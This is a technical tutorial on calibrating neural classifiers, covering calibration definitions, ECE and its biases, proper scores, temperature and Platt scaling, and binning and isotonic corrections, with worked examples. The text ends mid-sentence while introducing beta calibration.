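# Calibrating neural classifiers: post-hoc, train-time and out-of-distribution-based methods

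## What a calibrated classifier is and where the three families of methods act

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as a scan to one of several diagnoses. It also outputs a probability for that class, which people who act on the prediction often need as much as the class. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated classifier makes predictions with probability 0.8, about 80% of them are right.

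The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Fifteen of them gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain, and it rained on 8 of those occasions (53%), so these forecasts were a little low. A single forecast could not have shown this. Neural networks became a focus of calibration research after 2017, when Guo and colleagues reported that the networks' probabilities often failed to match the observed frequencies, mostly because the networks were overconfident.

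The mismatch matters because decisions depend on the predicted probabilities. Suppose a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss. Raising the alarm only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8 then minimizes expected cost, but only if events predicted with probability 0.8 happen 80% of the time. With a miscalibrated classifier, one has to search for a new threshold whenever the costs change.

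### From raw scores to three definitions of calibration

A network arrives at its probabilities in two steps. It first computes one raw score per class; these scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network predicts the first class, and its confidence, meaning the probability of the class it predicts, is 0.844. Nothing in the formula ties that figure to a frequency. Doubling all three logits leaves the predicted class as it was but moves the confidence to 0.980, so two networks can make identical predictions with very different confidence. (Temperature scaling, the simplest of the corrections, exploits exactly this freedom.)

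With more than two classes, "calibrated" has at least three meanings, which Silva Filho and colleagues distinguish. Here $Y$ is the true class, $\hat Y$ is the predicted class and $\hat p$ is the confidence.

- Top-class calibration, which they call confidence calibration, concerns the predicted class only: $P(Y = \hat Y \mid \hat p = c) = c$ for every confidence $c$.
- Classwise calibration makes the same demand of each class separately, whether or not it is the predicted one: $P(Y = k \mid p_k = s) = s$ for every class $k$ and value $s$.
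- Multiclass, or full, calibration concerns the whole vector of probabilities: $P(Y = k \mid p = q) = q_k$ for every class $k$ and every vector $q$.

A classifier can meet the top-class condition and still give badly wrong probabilities for the other classes. For example, if a classifier always outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0.0) and the true frequencies are 60%, 10% and 30%, its top class is perfectly calibrated, but it assigns zero probability to a class that occurs 30% of the time. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives a medical example in which a system assigns 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions. The patient most needs the probability of aggressive cancer to be reliable, even though it is not the top class.

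Full calibration implies both classwise and top-class calibration. Classwise calibration usually goes with top-class calibration but doesn't guarantee it. Silva Filho and colleagues construct an example of 40 cases where each class is calibrated on its own, but top-class predictions made with probability 0.4 are right only 35% of the time. The classwise check misses this because it pools all cases where a class gets probability 0.4, including those where another class gets 0.6, and the errors in the two groups offset each other.

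### Expected calibration error, and a forecast that defeats it

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the share of predictions in its bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

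Here is a classifier that makes 1,000 predictions at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.065. All three gaps run in the same direction, towards overconfidence.

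A trivial way to bring the ECE to 0 is to replace the three confidence levels with a single confidence of 0.785, since 785 of the 1,000 predictions are right. All predictions then fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, but the confidence no longer helps distinguish a safe prediction from a doubtful one. Kumar and colleagues make the same point with a collection of pictures that is half cats and half dogs, for which a model that outputs 0.5 for every picture is calibrated but useless.

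### Proper scores and their two parts

The constant forecast lacks refinement, which is how well a forecaster's outputs, regardless of their numerical values, separate cases with different labels. To penalize both miscalibration and poor refinement, statisticians use proper scores, which are losses whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The two most common are the Brier score and the log loss. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probabilities and the outcome, $\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. The log loss is $-\log p_k$ for the true class $k$. It is also called cross-entropy and is the standard training loss for classifiers.

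For a yes-or-no event a single squared difference is enough, and one line of algebra shows why the score is proper. If the event has true probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only the term $(p-q)^2$, which is zero when $p = q$. If $q$ is the observed frequency among all cases that received the forecast $p$, averaging $(p-q)^2$ over the forecasts gives the calibration error, and averaging $q(1-q)$ gives the refinement error. Sanders found this split for the Brier score in 1963, and Bröcker extended it to proper scores in general in 2009. For log loss, the calibration part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between forecast and frequency, and the refinement part is the entropy of the frequency.

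Treating "the prediction is right" as the event, the worked example comes out as follows.

| Confidence attached | ECE | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement part | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.55 | 0.065 | 0.152 | 0.005 | 0.147 | 0.479 |
| 0.785 for everything | 0 | 0.169 | 0 | 0.169 | 0.521 |
| 0.90 / 0.65 / 0.50 | 0 | 0.147 | 0 | 0.147 | 0.459 |

Both proper scores rank the constant forecast below the overconfident classifier that it was supposed to repair. The last row replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its group, which removes the calibration part and leaves the refinement part alone. (It uses the same 1,000 cases to fit and to judge the correction, which nobody should do in practice.)

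Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) turn that last row into a definition in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. Refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible remapping of a classifier's outputs, and calibration error is the loss that this remapping removes. They also found that the two errors reach their minimums at different points in training, so a network saved at its lowest total loss minimizes neither error.

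### Why binned ECE misleads

Most papers still report ECE, so its weaknesses affect how far their results can be trusted. Coarse bins hide errors. If 500 predictions at 0.82 are all right, and only 400 of another 500 at 0.98 are, a single bin from 0.8 to 1.0 has an average confidence and an accuracy of 0.90. The gap is zero, although every prediction is off by 0.18. Kumar and colleagues proved that for any choice of bins and any continuous, one-to-one output function, some data distribution makes the binned error 0 while the true error is at least 0.49. They also corrected the outputs of an image network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and measured an error of about 0.02 with the usual 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

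Small samples have the opposite effect and inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 20 predictions at 0.9, the expected number correct is 18, but the actual number varies by chance. Because ECE takes absolute values, these deviations never cancel, and the average gap in this bin is about 0.05. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 predictions and 15 equal-width bins each time, and found that ECE was systematically large. The bias is worst for the best-calibrated models, which is a problem because ECE is mainly used to confirm that a correction worked. It also affects which correction looks best. The paper compared three standard corrections on ten image networks. The best correction by ordinary binned ECE matched the best by a more careful estimate of the true error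 for three of the ten networks. With an estimator that uses equally filled bins and sets their number from the data, the two matched for seven.

By design, ECE covers only the top class and pools all classes before binning, so overconfidence on trucks can offset underconfidence on cats. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) applied a correction called histogram binning on ImageNet, and ECE fell by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015. When they measured the error with separate bins for each class, it fell by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181. Their static calibration error addresses both limitations by computing the binned gap for every class's probability and averaging over classes.

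Reports differ on how much the choice of bins matters in practice. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), a study of networks that label every pixel of an image, found the same ranking of methods with anything from 20 to 50 bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) studied the percentages that the language model GPT-5.2 gives when asked how sure it is, and found that ECE differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins. Those percentages cluster on a few values such as 95 and 100, so moving a bin's edge slightly can put a large share of the answers in a different bin. Large differences between methods probably remain when the bins change, but an improvement in ECE from 0.020 to 0.015 on a few thousand images may well not.

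No estimator removes the problem entirely. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a hardness result for the squared version of the error. For any estimator and any sample size, there is a distribution for which the estimator's expected value is wrong by at least $c(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is a probability inside a range that the model can output. At $c = 0.5$ that is 0.125. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption, and they assume that miscalibration doesn't change abruptly as the forecast changes. Instead of using bins, they sort the cases by forecast and multiply each case's error (outcome minus forecast) by its neighbour's. These products average out to zero if the model is calibrated, and the average is positive if neighbours tend to err in the same direction. To compare corrections of one fixed model, it is easier to measure how far each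 correction lowers a proper score, as Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) do in *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments.

### Ranking, and two kinds of shift

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a score ranks cases. It is the probability that a random case of one kind scores higher than a random case of the other, with ties counting half. In the worked example, a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one with probability 0.72. The constant forecast gets 0.5, the same as random guessing. The corrected confidences of 0.90, 0.65 and 0.50 also get 0.72, since the correction kept the order. A high AUROC therefore doesn't indicate whether the confidences match the actual accuracy.

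Researchers also use the same measure to distinguish inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that do not. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is drawn from a different distribution than the training data, and an OOD score is a number meant to show how unlike the training data an input is. The term "OOD" covers two quite different situations.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ while the relation between input and label, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. For example, a camera system trained by day and used at night receives images of the same cars and cyclists at a different brightness and contrast. Every input still has a valid label, so accuracy and calibration are still defined, but calibration can fail. Suppose half of the predictions made with confidence 0.9 are easy cases that are always right and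 half are hard cases that are right 80% of the time, so that 90% are right overall. If the new conditions bring three hard cases for every easy one, only 85% of the predictions at 0.9 are right.

Semantic shift occurs when inputs belong to none of the network's classes. Every prediction on such an input is wrong, so any confidence is too high. If 100 of these inputs are added to the worked example at a confidence of 0.75, accuracy in that group drops from 65% (195 of 300) to 49% (195 of 400). Correcting the confidence from 0.75 to 0.65 would no longer be enough, and no rule based only on confidence could separate the new inputs from the 300 ordinary ones.

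The two shifts can occur separately or together, and a result for one does not carry over to the other. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. Terminology varies across papers. *COOkeD* (2025), like much work on OOD detection, counts an input as out-of-distribution only under semantic shift and expects the classifier to handle other shifts, whereas papers on calibration often call a change of style alone "out-of-domain".

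### The three families

The division into three families comes from *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a new training loss and sorts earlier work into post-hoc calibration, train-time calibration and calibration through OOD detection.

A post-hoc method is applied after training and leaves the network's weights unchanged. It learns a map from old probabilities to new ones, using the network's outputs on a calibration set of labelled data kept out of training. Because it needs only outputs from the network, it works even when the network's internals are inaccessible. However, it cannot lower the refinement error. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with ten cases in three classes. Six cases receive the same output, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), although their inputs are of two kinds with different class frequencies. A perfect post-hoc map changes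 that output to the class frequencies of all six cases combined, roughly (0.17, 0.50, 0.33), but it must give all six the same output. It removes the calibration part of the total Brier score, 0.19 of 0.71, and leaves 0.52. A model that distinguished the two kinds would score 0.45.

A train-time method changes the loss, the targets or the training procedure so that the network gives calibrated outputs directly. It requires control over training, so someone who has only a finished model can't use it, but it can adjust every weight. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues mainly argue that millions of parameters can adapt the confidence to the particular image or pixel, whereas temperature scaling has only one parameter. They also count it as an advantage that no calibration set is necessary. Fitting doesn't require one, but their loss has a weight that is typically chosen on a validation set, so the method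 reduces the need for held-out labels without removing it.

OOD-based methods use some sign that an input is unlike the training data to lower the confidence or withhold the prediction. The sign may come from the outputs, from the network's internal activations, or from examples of unfamiliar inputs shown during training. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs need not calibrate the network, although Hebbalaguppe and colleagues reason that learning to do so reduces overconfidence and thereby calibrates it. In the worked example, a perfect detector would remove the 100 unfamiliar inputs, but the predictions at 0.95 would still be right 90% of the time. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also use the category loosely, including in it the 2017 study by Guo and colleagues of how depth, width and weight decay affect calibration, which has little to do with unfamiliar inputs.

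The grouping is loose because "post-hoc" and "train-time" describe when a method acts, while "OOD-based" describes the information it uses. A method can be either post-hoc or train-time, and either OOD-based or not, which gives four combinations.

| | No sign of unfamiliarity | Uses a sign of unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Softer targets, other losses, calibration penalties | Training for low confidence on unfamiliar inputs |
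| After training | Temperature scaling and richer maps | Flagging unfamiliar inputs, or lowering their confidence |

A method can belong to two families at once, and Hebbalaguppe and colleagues allow for this when they write that rejection can happen "at train-time or post-hoc". One example is *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), a method for detecting unfamiliar images. It trains a network to tell each image from altered copies of itself, such as rotated ones, and computes an OOD score from what the network has learned. An extended version trains classifiers that are less overconfident on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The line between post-hoc and train-time methods can also blur. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) builds the fitting step of post-hoc methods into ordinary training and uses no held-out calibration data.

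### Other ways of dividing the field

Other authors divide the methods differently, and they disagree most about where OOD detection belongs. *Multiclass Alignment of Confidence and Certainty for Network Calibration* (2023) keeps the post-hoc and train-time families but puts the rejection of unfamiliar inputs under "other" methods. Silva Filho and colleagues leave such inputs out of their survey. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, uses four groups: post-hoc methods, regularisation (roughly the train-time family), uncertainty estimation, and hybrids of these.

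Uncertainty estimation is the group most clearly missing from the threefold scheme. It includes Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over the weights instead of one fixed set and average the predictions over it; Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same input several times with random parts of the network switched off; and ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. *FedLAS* (2026), another paper with a new training method, also lists these separately from post-hoc corrections. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) puts them at the centre of the subject. Its five families are all Bayesian methods, dropout, ensembles or substitutes for these that need less computation. It treats post-hoc calibration as a related tool and OOD detection as one of the tasks that use uncertainty estimates.

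An ensemble fits badly into the four cells above because its members come from training, their outputs are averaged at prediction time, and their disagreement can indicate that an input is unfamiliar.

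## Temperature scaling: one number fitted after training

Temperature scaling is the simplest post-hoc method, and papers that propose other methods usually compare against it. It divides all the logits of a finished network by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

To apply it, one

1. trains the network as usual and freezes its weights;
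2. runs the network on a calibration set and stores the logits and the true classes;
3. searches for the $T$ that gives the lowest average log loss on the stored logits;
4. divides the logits of every later input by that $T$.

The table shows the effect of four temperatures on the logits 4, 1 and 0. The last column is the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Its maximum for three classes is $\ln 3 = 1.099$.

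| $T$ | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | 0.274 |
| 2 | 0.736 | 0.164 | 0.100 | 0.752 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 1.037 |

Setting $T = 2$ takes the square root of the odds between any two classes, so class 1 goes from 20 times as probable as class 2 to about 4.5 times. Class 1 remains the most probable at every temperature, so accuracy doesn't change.

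Temperature scaling can be applied to a model's probabilities without access to its logits. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the same probabilities as dividing the logits by $T$.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. At $T = 1$, logits of 1.3, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.647, and logits of 0.5, 0 and −10 give 0.622. At $T = 2$, the confidences are 0.489 and 0.560, so their order is reversed. Temperature scaling can therefore change the AUROC of the confidence slightly, but it doesn't change the refinement error of the full set of probabilities, because anyone who knows $T$ can undo the scaling.

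### A fit by hand

Suppose that a two-class network always gives the predicted class a logit 4 higher than the other class. Its confidence is then always $1/(1+e^{-4}) = 0.982$, but suppose only 88% of its predictions are right. Dividing by $T$ shrinks the gap to $4/T$, and the average log loss is

$$L(T) = -0.88 \ln c - 0.12 \ln(1-c), \qquad c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4/T}}$$

Log loss is a proper score, so it is lowest when the confidence $c$ equals 0.88. That requires a gap of $\ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99$, and so

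$$T = \frac{4}{\ln(0.88/0.12)} \approx 2.01$$

The next table compares the observed log loss with the expected log loss, which is the average loss the network would have if its probabilities were correct.

| $T$ | Confidence | Observed log loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.498 | 0.090 |
| 2.01 | 0.880 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| 4 | 0.731 | 0.433 | 0.582 |

An overconfident network has a higher loss than its own probabilities imply, and an underconfident one has a lower loss. At the best temperature, the actual and implied losses are equal.

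The fit needs few labels because it estimates only one number. In this example, with 1,000 calibration cases, the standard error is about 0.1 for $T$ and about 0.01 for the confidence. With 100 cases, it is about 0.3 for $T$ and about 0.03 for the confidence.

### Why the search for a temperature is easy

Mattei and Loureiro prove that this matching of losses holds for any number of classes and any logits. They work with the inverse temperature $\beta = 1/T$, for which the slope of the average log loss is

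$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\bigl(\text{observed log loss} - \text{expected log loss}\bigr)$$

The slope is zero where the two losses agree. The second derivative is the average variance of a logit when one draws the class from the scaled probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in $1/T$, which means that its curve has a single valley and a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. (It is not convex in $T$ itself. In the worked example the curve flattens out towards $\ln 2 = 0.693$ as $T$ grows.)

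Almost any one-dimensional search will therefore find the minimum. In their work on early stopping, Berta and colleagues recommend bisection, which checks the sign of the slope at the midpoint of an interval and keeps the half that contains the minimum. Twenty steps narrow the interval about a millionfold. The Python library scikit-learn uses a standard one-dimensional minimizer.

Clarté and colleagues proposed in 2023 to choose the $T$ at which average confidence equals accuracy, instead of the $T$ that minimizes log loss. Both methods give the same temperature in the worked example, since all predictions there have the same confidence, but they generally give different ones. Mattei and Loureiro describe Clarté and colleagues' method as competitive.

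Raising the temperature $T$ increases the entropy of each prediction and lowers its highest probability, unless all the logits are equal. Most other reasonable measures of spread also increase. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the scaled one is the closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so temperature scaling reaches a chosen level of uncertainty with the smallest change by that measure. These results apply to each input separately. The average probability of a class over many inputs can move in unexpected ways, and a language model that applies a temperature at each word can produce less varied text at a higher temperature.

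The other result concerns general linear corrections, which replace the logits $z$ by $Wz + b$, with a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the only such correction that never changes the predicted class is temperature scaling. Their proof uses ties between classes. If all logits are zero, the correction must keep every class tied, so all entries of $b$ are equal. Ties among two or three classes then force all entries in a column of $W$ to be equal, apart from the one on the diagonal. The correction therefore multiplies every logit by the same number and adds the same amount to each, and the softmax ignores the added amount. A more flexible correction must be nonlinear or risk changing some predictions.

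### Calibration sets without errors

The fit fails when the network classifies every calibration case correctly. Raising the confidence then always lowers the loss, so the search drives $T$ towards zero and every confidence towards 1. A mistake on new data would then have a very large log loss.

Occasionally this is the right answer because the labels are certain. Mattei and Loureiro point out that more often the calibration set is too small. A network with 98% accuracy has about a 13% chance of making no errors on 100 cases. Matching average confidence to accuracy doesn't help in that case, because the accuracy measured on the calibration set is 1.

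They mention two remedies. One is to require $T \ge 1$, which prevents the correction from raising the confidence but also from repairing an underconfident network. The other, which Berta and colleagues use, is a mild form of smoothing. Suppose the two-class network with its gap of 4 gets 100 out of 100 cases right. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure makes the accuracy 101/102, and the fitted temperature is $4/\ln 101 = 0.87$ instead of zero.

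### Platt scaling and other ancestors

The method has an older relative for two classes. In 1999 John Platt wanted probabilities from support vector machines, classifiers whose raw output is a score without a probability attached. Platt scaling passes the score $s$ through a logistic curve,

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimize log loss. If $s$ is the gap between a network's two logits, temperature scaling is the special case $a = 1/T$, $b = 0$.

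The missing $b$ matters if the network is biased towards one class. Suppose that cases with a gap of 0, and so a probability of 0.5, turn out positive 70% of the time. Temperature scaling leaves 0.5 unchanged at any temperature. Platt scaling with $b = \ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ raises it to 0.7, but also changes some predicted classes.

Platt scaling also needs unbounded scores as input. When Silva Filho and colleagues applied it directly to probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, it did little for an overconfident model and made a small neural network's calibration worse over parts of the range. Converting the probabilities to logits first makes them unbounded.

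The one-parameter version is older still. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician D. R. Cox, who used it in 1958 to test forecasts of yes-or-no events. Cox estimated $\beta$ and checked whether it differed from 1. He took a value between 0 and 1 to mean that the "probabilities vary too much", so the forecasts were overconfident. Medical researchers still use variants of this test.

### The 2017 experiments

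Temperature scaling became the standard correction for neural networks after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) tested it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They compared six post-hoc methods in each of 19 experiments, 15 with images and 4 with text. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained on 45,000 images, fitted the corrections on 5,000 and tested on 10,000. Some of the results follow, with ECE computed from 15 bins.

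| Data and network | ECE before | ECE after | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer ResNet | 0.165 | 0.013 | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| CIFAR-100, 5-layer LeNet | 0.049 | 0.020 | 1.664 | 1.656 |
| ImageNet, 152-layer ResNet | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.896 | 0.866 |
| 20 News (articles) | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.795 | 0.739 |
| Reuters (articles) | 0.0085 | 0.0091 | 0.102 | 0.099 |

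The large ResNet was much more accurate than the old LeNet (28% error against 45%) but also much more overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that greater depth and width, batch normalization and weaker penalties on large weights were all associated with worse calibration, though they didn't claim that these caused it. They suggested that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence. Late in one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test log loss got worse. If training mainly inflates the logits, dividing them by a constant is a natural fix.

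Temperature scaling did not beat other methods as consistently as the paper's summary suggests. It had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image experiments and in none of the 4 text experiments. Some of these differences are too small to interpret. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that the well-known CIFAR-100 result, an ECE of 0.012, is below the smallest value that the test could reliably measure. Wang puts this noise floor at $(L\varepsilon/m)^{1/3}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, $m$ is the number of test cases and $L$ limits how quickly miscalibration can change with confidence. For the 110-layer ResNet, taking $L = 1$ gives about 0.03. This is only a rough figure, because the formula describes how the worst-case error scales, but with a floor anywhere near 0.03, the ResNet's ECE of 0.013 is indistinguishable from another network's 0.020. The ResNet's fall from 0.165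 to 0.013 is still far too large to be noise.

Log loss gives stronger evidence for the method than ECE does, since it needs no bins. It fell in all 19 experiments, even on Reuters, where ECE rose slightly. Berta and colleagues estimate refinement error as the loss that remains after temperature scaling. By that estimate, 0.454 of the ResNet's original log loss of 1.498 was calibration error, and the other 1.044 was refinement error, which temperature scaling could not remove.

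Guo and colleagues also fitted a separate multiplier for each class, but the multipliers came out nearly equal, so the extra parameters brought almost no improvement. These results describe networks from 2017. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), found that the newest image models at the time, especially those that don't use convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Some later models are underconfident and need a temperature below 1.

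### Errors that need different corrections

A single temperature either lowers the confidence of every prediction or raises it, so it can't correct both errors in a network that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) describes a case in which fitting a single temperature made calibration worse. The paper tested Laya, a model that reads a text and chooses among options supplied by the user, on 1,065 questions. Laya was overconfident on questions with 12 options, with an average confidence of 0.947 and an accuracy of 0.722. It was underconfident on questions with three to five options, with an average confidence of 0.633 and an accuracy of 0.687. Fitting one temperature for all questions raised the ECE from 0.073 to 0.173.

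Minimizing a proper score can make calibration worse because a change in temperature moves large logits further, which gives those cases more influence on the fit. In a simplified calculation that treats the two groups as two-class problems, with the confidences, accuracies and sizes that Khan and Misri report (270 and 681 questions), the best common temperature is about 2.25. It improves the first group's confidence by lowering it from 0.947 to 0.78, but it also lowers the second group's from 0.633 to 0.56, which more than doubles that group's error.

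Fitting a separate temperature for each group reduced the average ECE across groups from 0.143 to 0.073. Fitting on only ten labelled questions per group still reduced it to 0.089. The questions were synthetic and a language model supplied the labels, so the exact figures may not carry over to real use. The method also requires knowing the groups in advance.

Classes can differ in the same way. Silva Filho and colleagues trained a small network on artificial data with three equally common classes. Temperature scaling improved the probabilities of two classes between 0.1 and 0.4 but made them worse elsewhere, because it applied the same map to classes that needed different ones. This contrasts with the nearly equal multipliers reported in 2017. Whether one number is enough depends on the network and the data, and can't be determined from a pooled ECE.

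Even two classes with simple bell-shaped data can need more than one number. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, consider two Gaussian classes with different spreads and a classifier whose logit $\ell$ is a weighted sum of the inputs. The correct probability is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\ell^2 + b\ell + c)}}$$

and a temperature can adjust only $b$. The squared term appears because extreme values in either direction come mostly from the wider class. Suppose that class 0 has mean −1 and standard deviation 1, class 1 has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and both are equally common. If the classifier uses the input itself as its logit, an input of −4 gets a probability of 0.018 for class 1. The true probability is 0.66. No positive temperature can bring the estimate above 0.5.

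### Classes that overlap

In all these examples the temperature came from a finite calibration set, but even unlimited data can leave a large error. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove that in some situations no temperature avoids this, even one chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities. Their argument concerns inputs that could belong to either of two classes.

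Suppose a problem has 100 classes, and in one region classes A and B overlap and are equally likely, so the right probabilities there are 0.5 each. A network that has learned every training label perfectly is confident of A near a training example labelled A. Suppose it gives A a logit of 10 and every other class, including B, a logit of 0. The best temperature is $10/\ln 99 = 2.18$, which lowers A's probability to the correct value of 0.5. The other half is split equally between B and the 98 classes that never occur in this region, so B gets only 0.005. The average log loss is 2.99, whereas the correct probabilities would give 0.69. Top-class ECE would not reveal the problem, because A's probability is right.

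The theorem generalizes this example. If there are $k$ classes and a share $1-\alpha$ of each class lies in an overlap, the remaining error is at least of order $(1-\alpha-1/k)\log k$. For a fixed overlap, this error grows with the number of classes, and as $k$ grows the scaled network becomes no better than a uniform guess. The proof assumes that the network fits all its training labels by a wide margin, that its logits hardly change close to a training example, and that the losing classes have nearly equal logits.

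The theorem depends heavily on its assumption about the losing classes. If the network in the example gave B a logit of 8 instead of 0, the best temperature would leave a loss of 0.99, and most of the damage would be gone. The theorem also doesn't show that richer post-hoc corrections would fail. A correction that learned how often A and B are confused could move probability from A to B.

Chidambaram and Ge contrast this with Mixup, a training method that blends examples and their labels. They prove that, under extra conditions on the data, the error of one version of Mixup stays bounded however much the classes overlap. Mixup also did better in their experiments, but the size of the gap is doubtful. In one experiment, two classes overlapped so heavily that even an ideal classifier would be right only about 53% of the time. The log loss was 4.30 after ordinary training and temperature scaling,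 and 0.82 with Mixup. Yet a very high temperature brings any two-class network close to a uniform guess, which has a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.69$. On CIFAR-100 without added label noise, they report a loss of 5.50 after scaling, although a uniform guess would give $\ln 100 = 4.61$. A temperature that minimized the loss on representative calibration data could not do so much worse than guessing. Either the search for the temperature stopped early or the calibration data did not resemble the test data, so the theorem is better evidence of a limit to temperature scaling than these measurements are.

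## More flexible corrections fitted after training

Post-hoc maps with more parameters than temperature scaling can raise some probabilities while lowering others, treat classes differently, or move probability from one class to another. They need more calibration data, and most can change the predicted class.

### Step functions

Zadrozny and Elkan introduced histogram binning in 2001 for yes-or-no events. One

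1. divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of calibration cases;
2. computes the share of calibration cases in each bin for which the event happened;
3. replaces every later probability with the share for its bin.

In symbols, a probability $p$ in bin $B$ becomes

$$g(p) = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i:\,p_i \in B} y_i$$

where $n_B$ is the number of calibration cases in the bin and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened. Ten bins mean ten fitted numbers. They can correct overconfidence in one range and underconfidence in another, but all cases in a bin get the same output.

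Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function $g$ that minimizes $\sum_i (y_i - g(p_i))^2$, and the data determine where its steps fall. The usual algorithm sorts the calibration cases by probability $p_i$, starts with each outcome $y_i$ as its own step, and merges neighbouring steps into their average whenever a higher one comes before a lower one. Suppose the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The 1 at 0.3 comes before a 0, so the two merge into a step of 1/2. Another 0 follows, so all three merge into a step of 1/3. The fitted values are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

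The number of steps in isotonic regression grows with the data, so there is no fixed parameter count. Its main weakness is in the outer steps, where the fitted probability can be exactly 0 or 1. If the map gives an input of 0.9 a probability of 1 and a later case with that input has outcome 0, the log loss for that case is infinite. A variant called centred isotonic regression places each step's value at the middle of the step and connects these points with straight lines, so different inputs mostly keep different outputs.

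Isotonic regression depends on ranking the cases, and Silva Filho and colleagues point out that it has no straightforward multiclass version, because a ranking can separate only two groups. The usual workaround is one-versus-rest calibration, which fits a separate yes-or-no map for each class and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a network outputs (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and the three maps give 0.45, 0.55 and 0.10. These add up to 1.10, so rescaling gives 0.41, 0.50 and 0.09. The predicted class has changed from the first to the second, and rescaling has moved the second class's probability away from 0.55, the frequency estimated by its own map.

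### Smooth curves

Two smooth maps for yes-or-no events need only three numbers each. Quadratic scaling fits the coefficients $a$, $b$ and $c$ of the squared-logit formula that corrects two Gaussian classes with different spreads. Beta calibration uses

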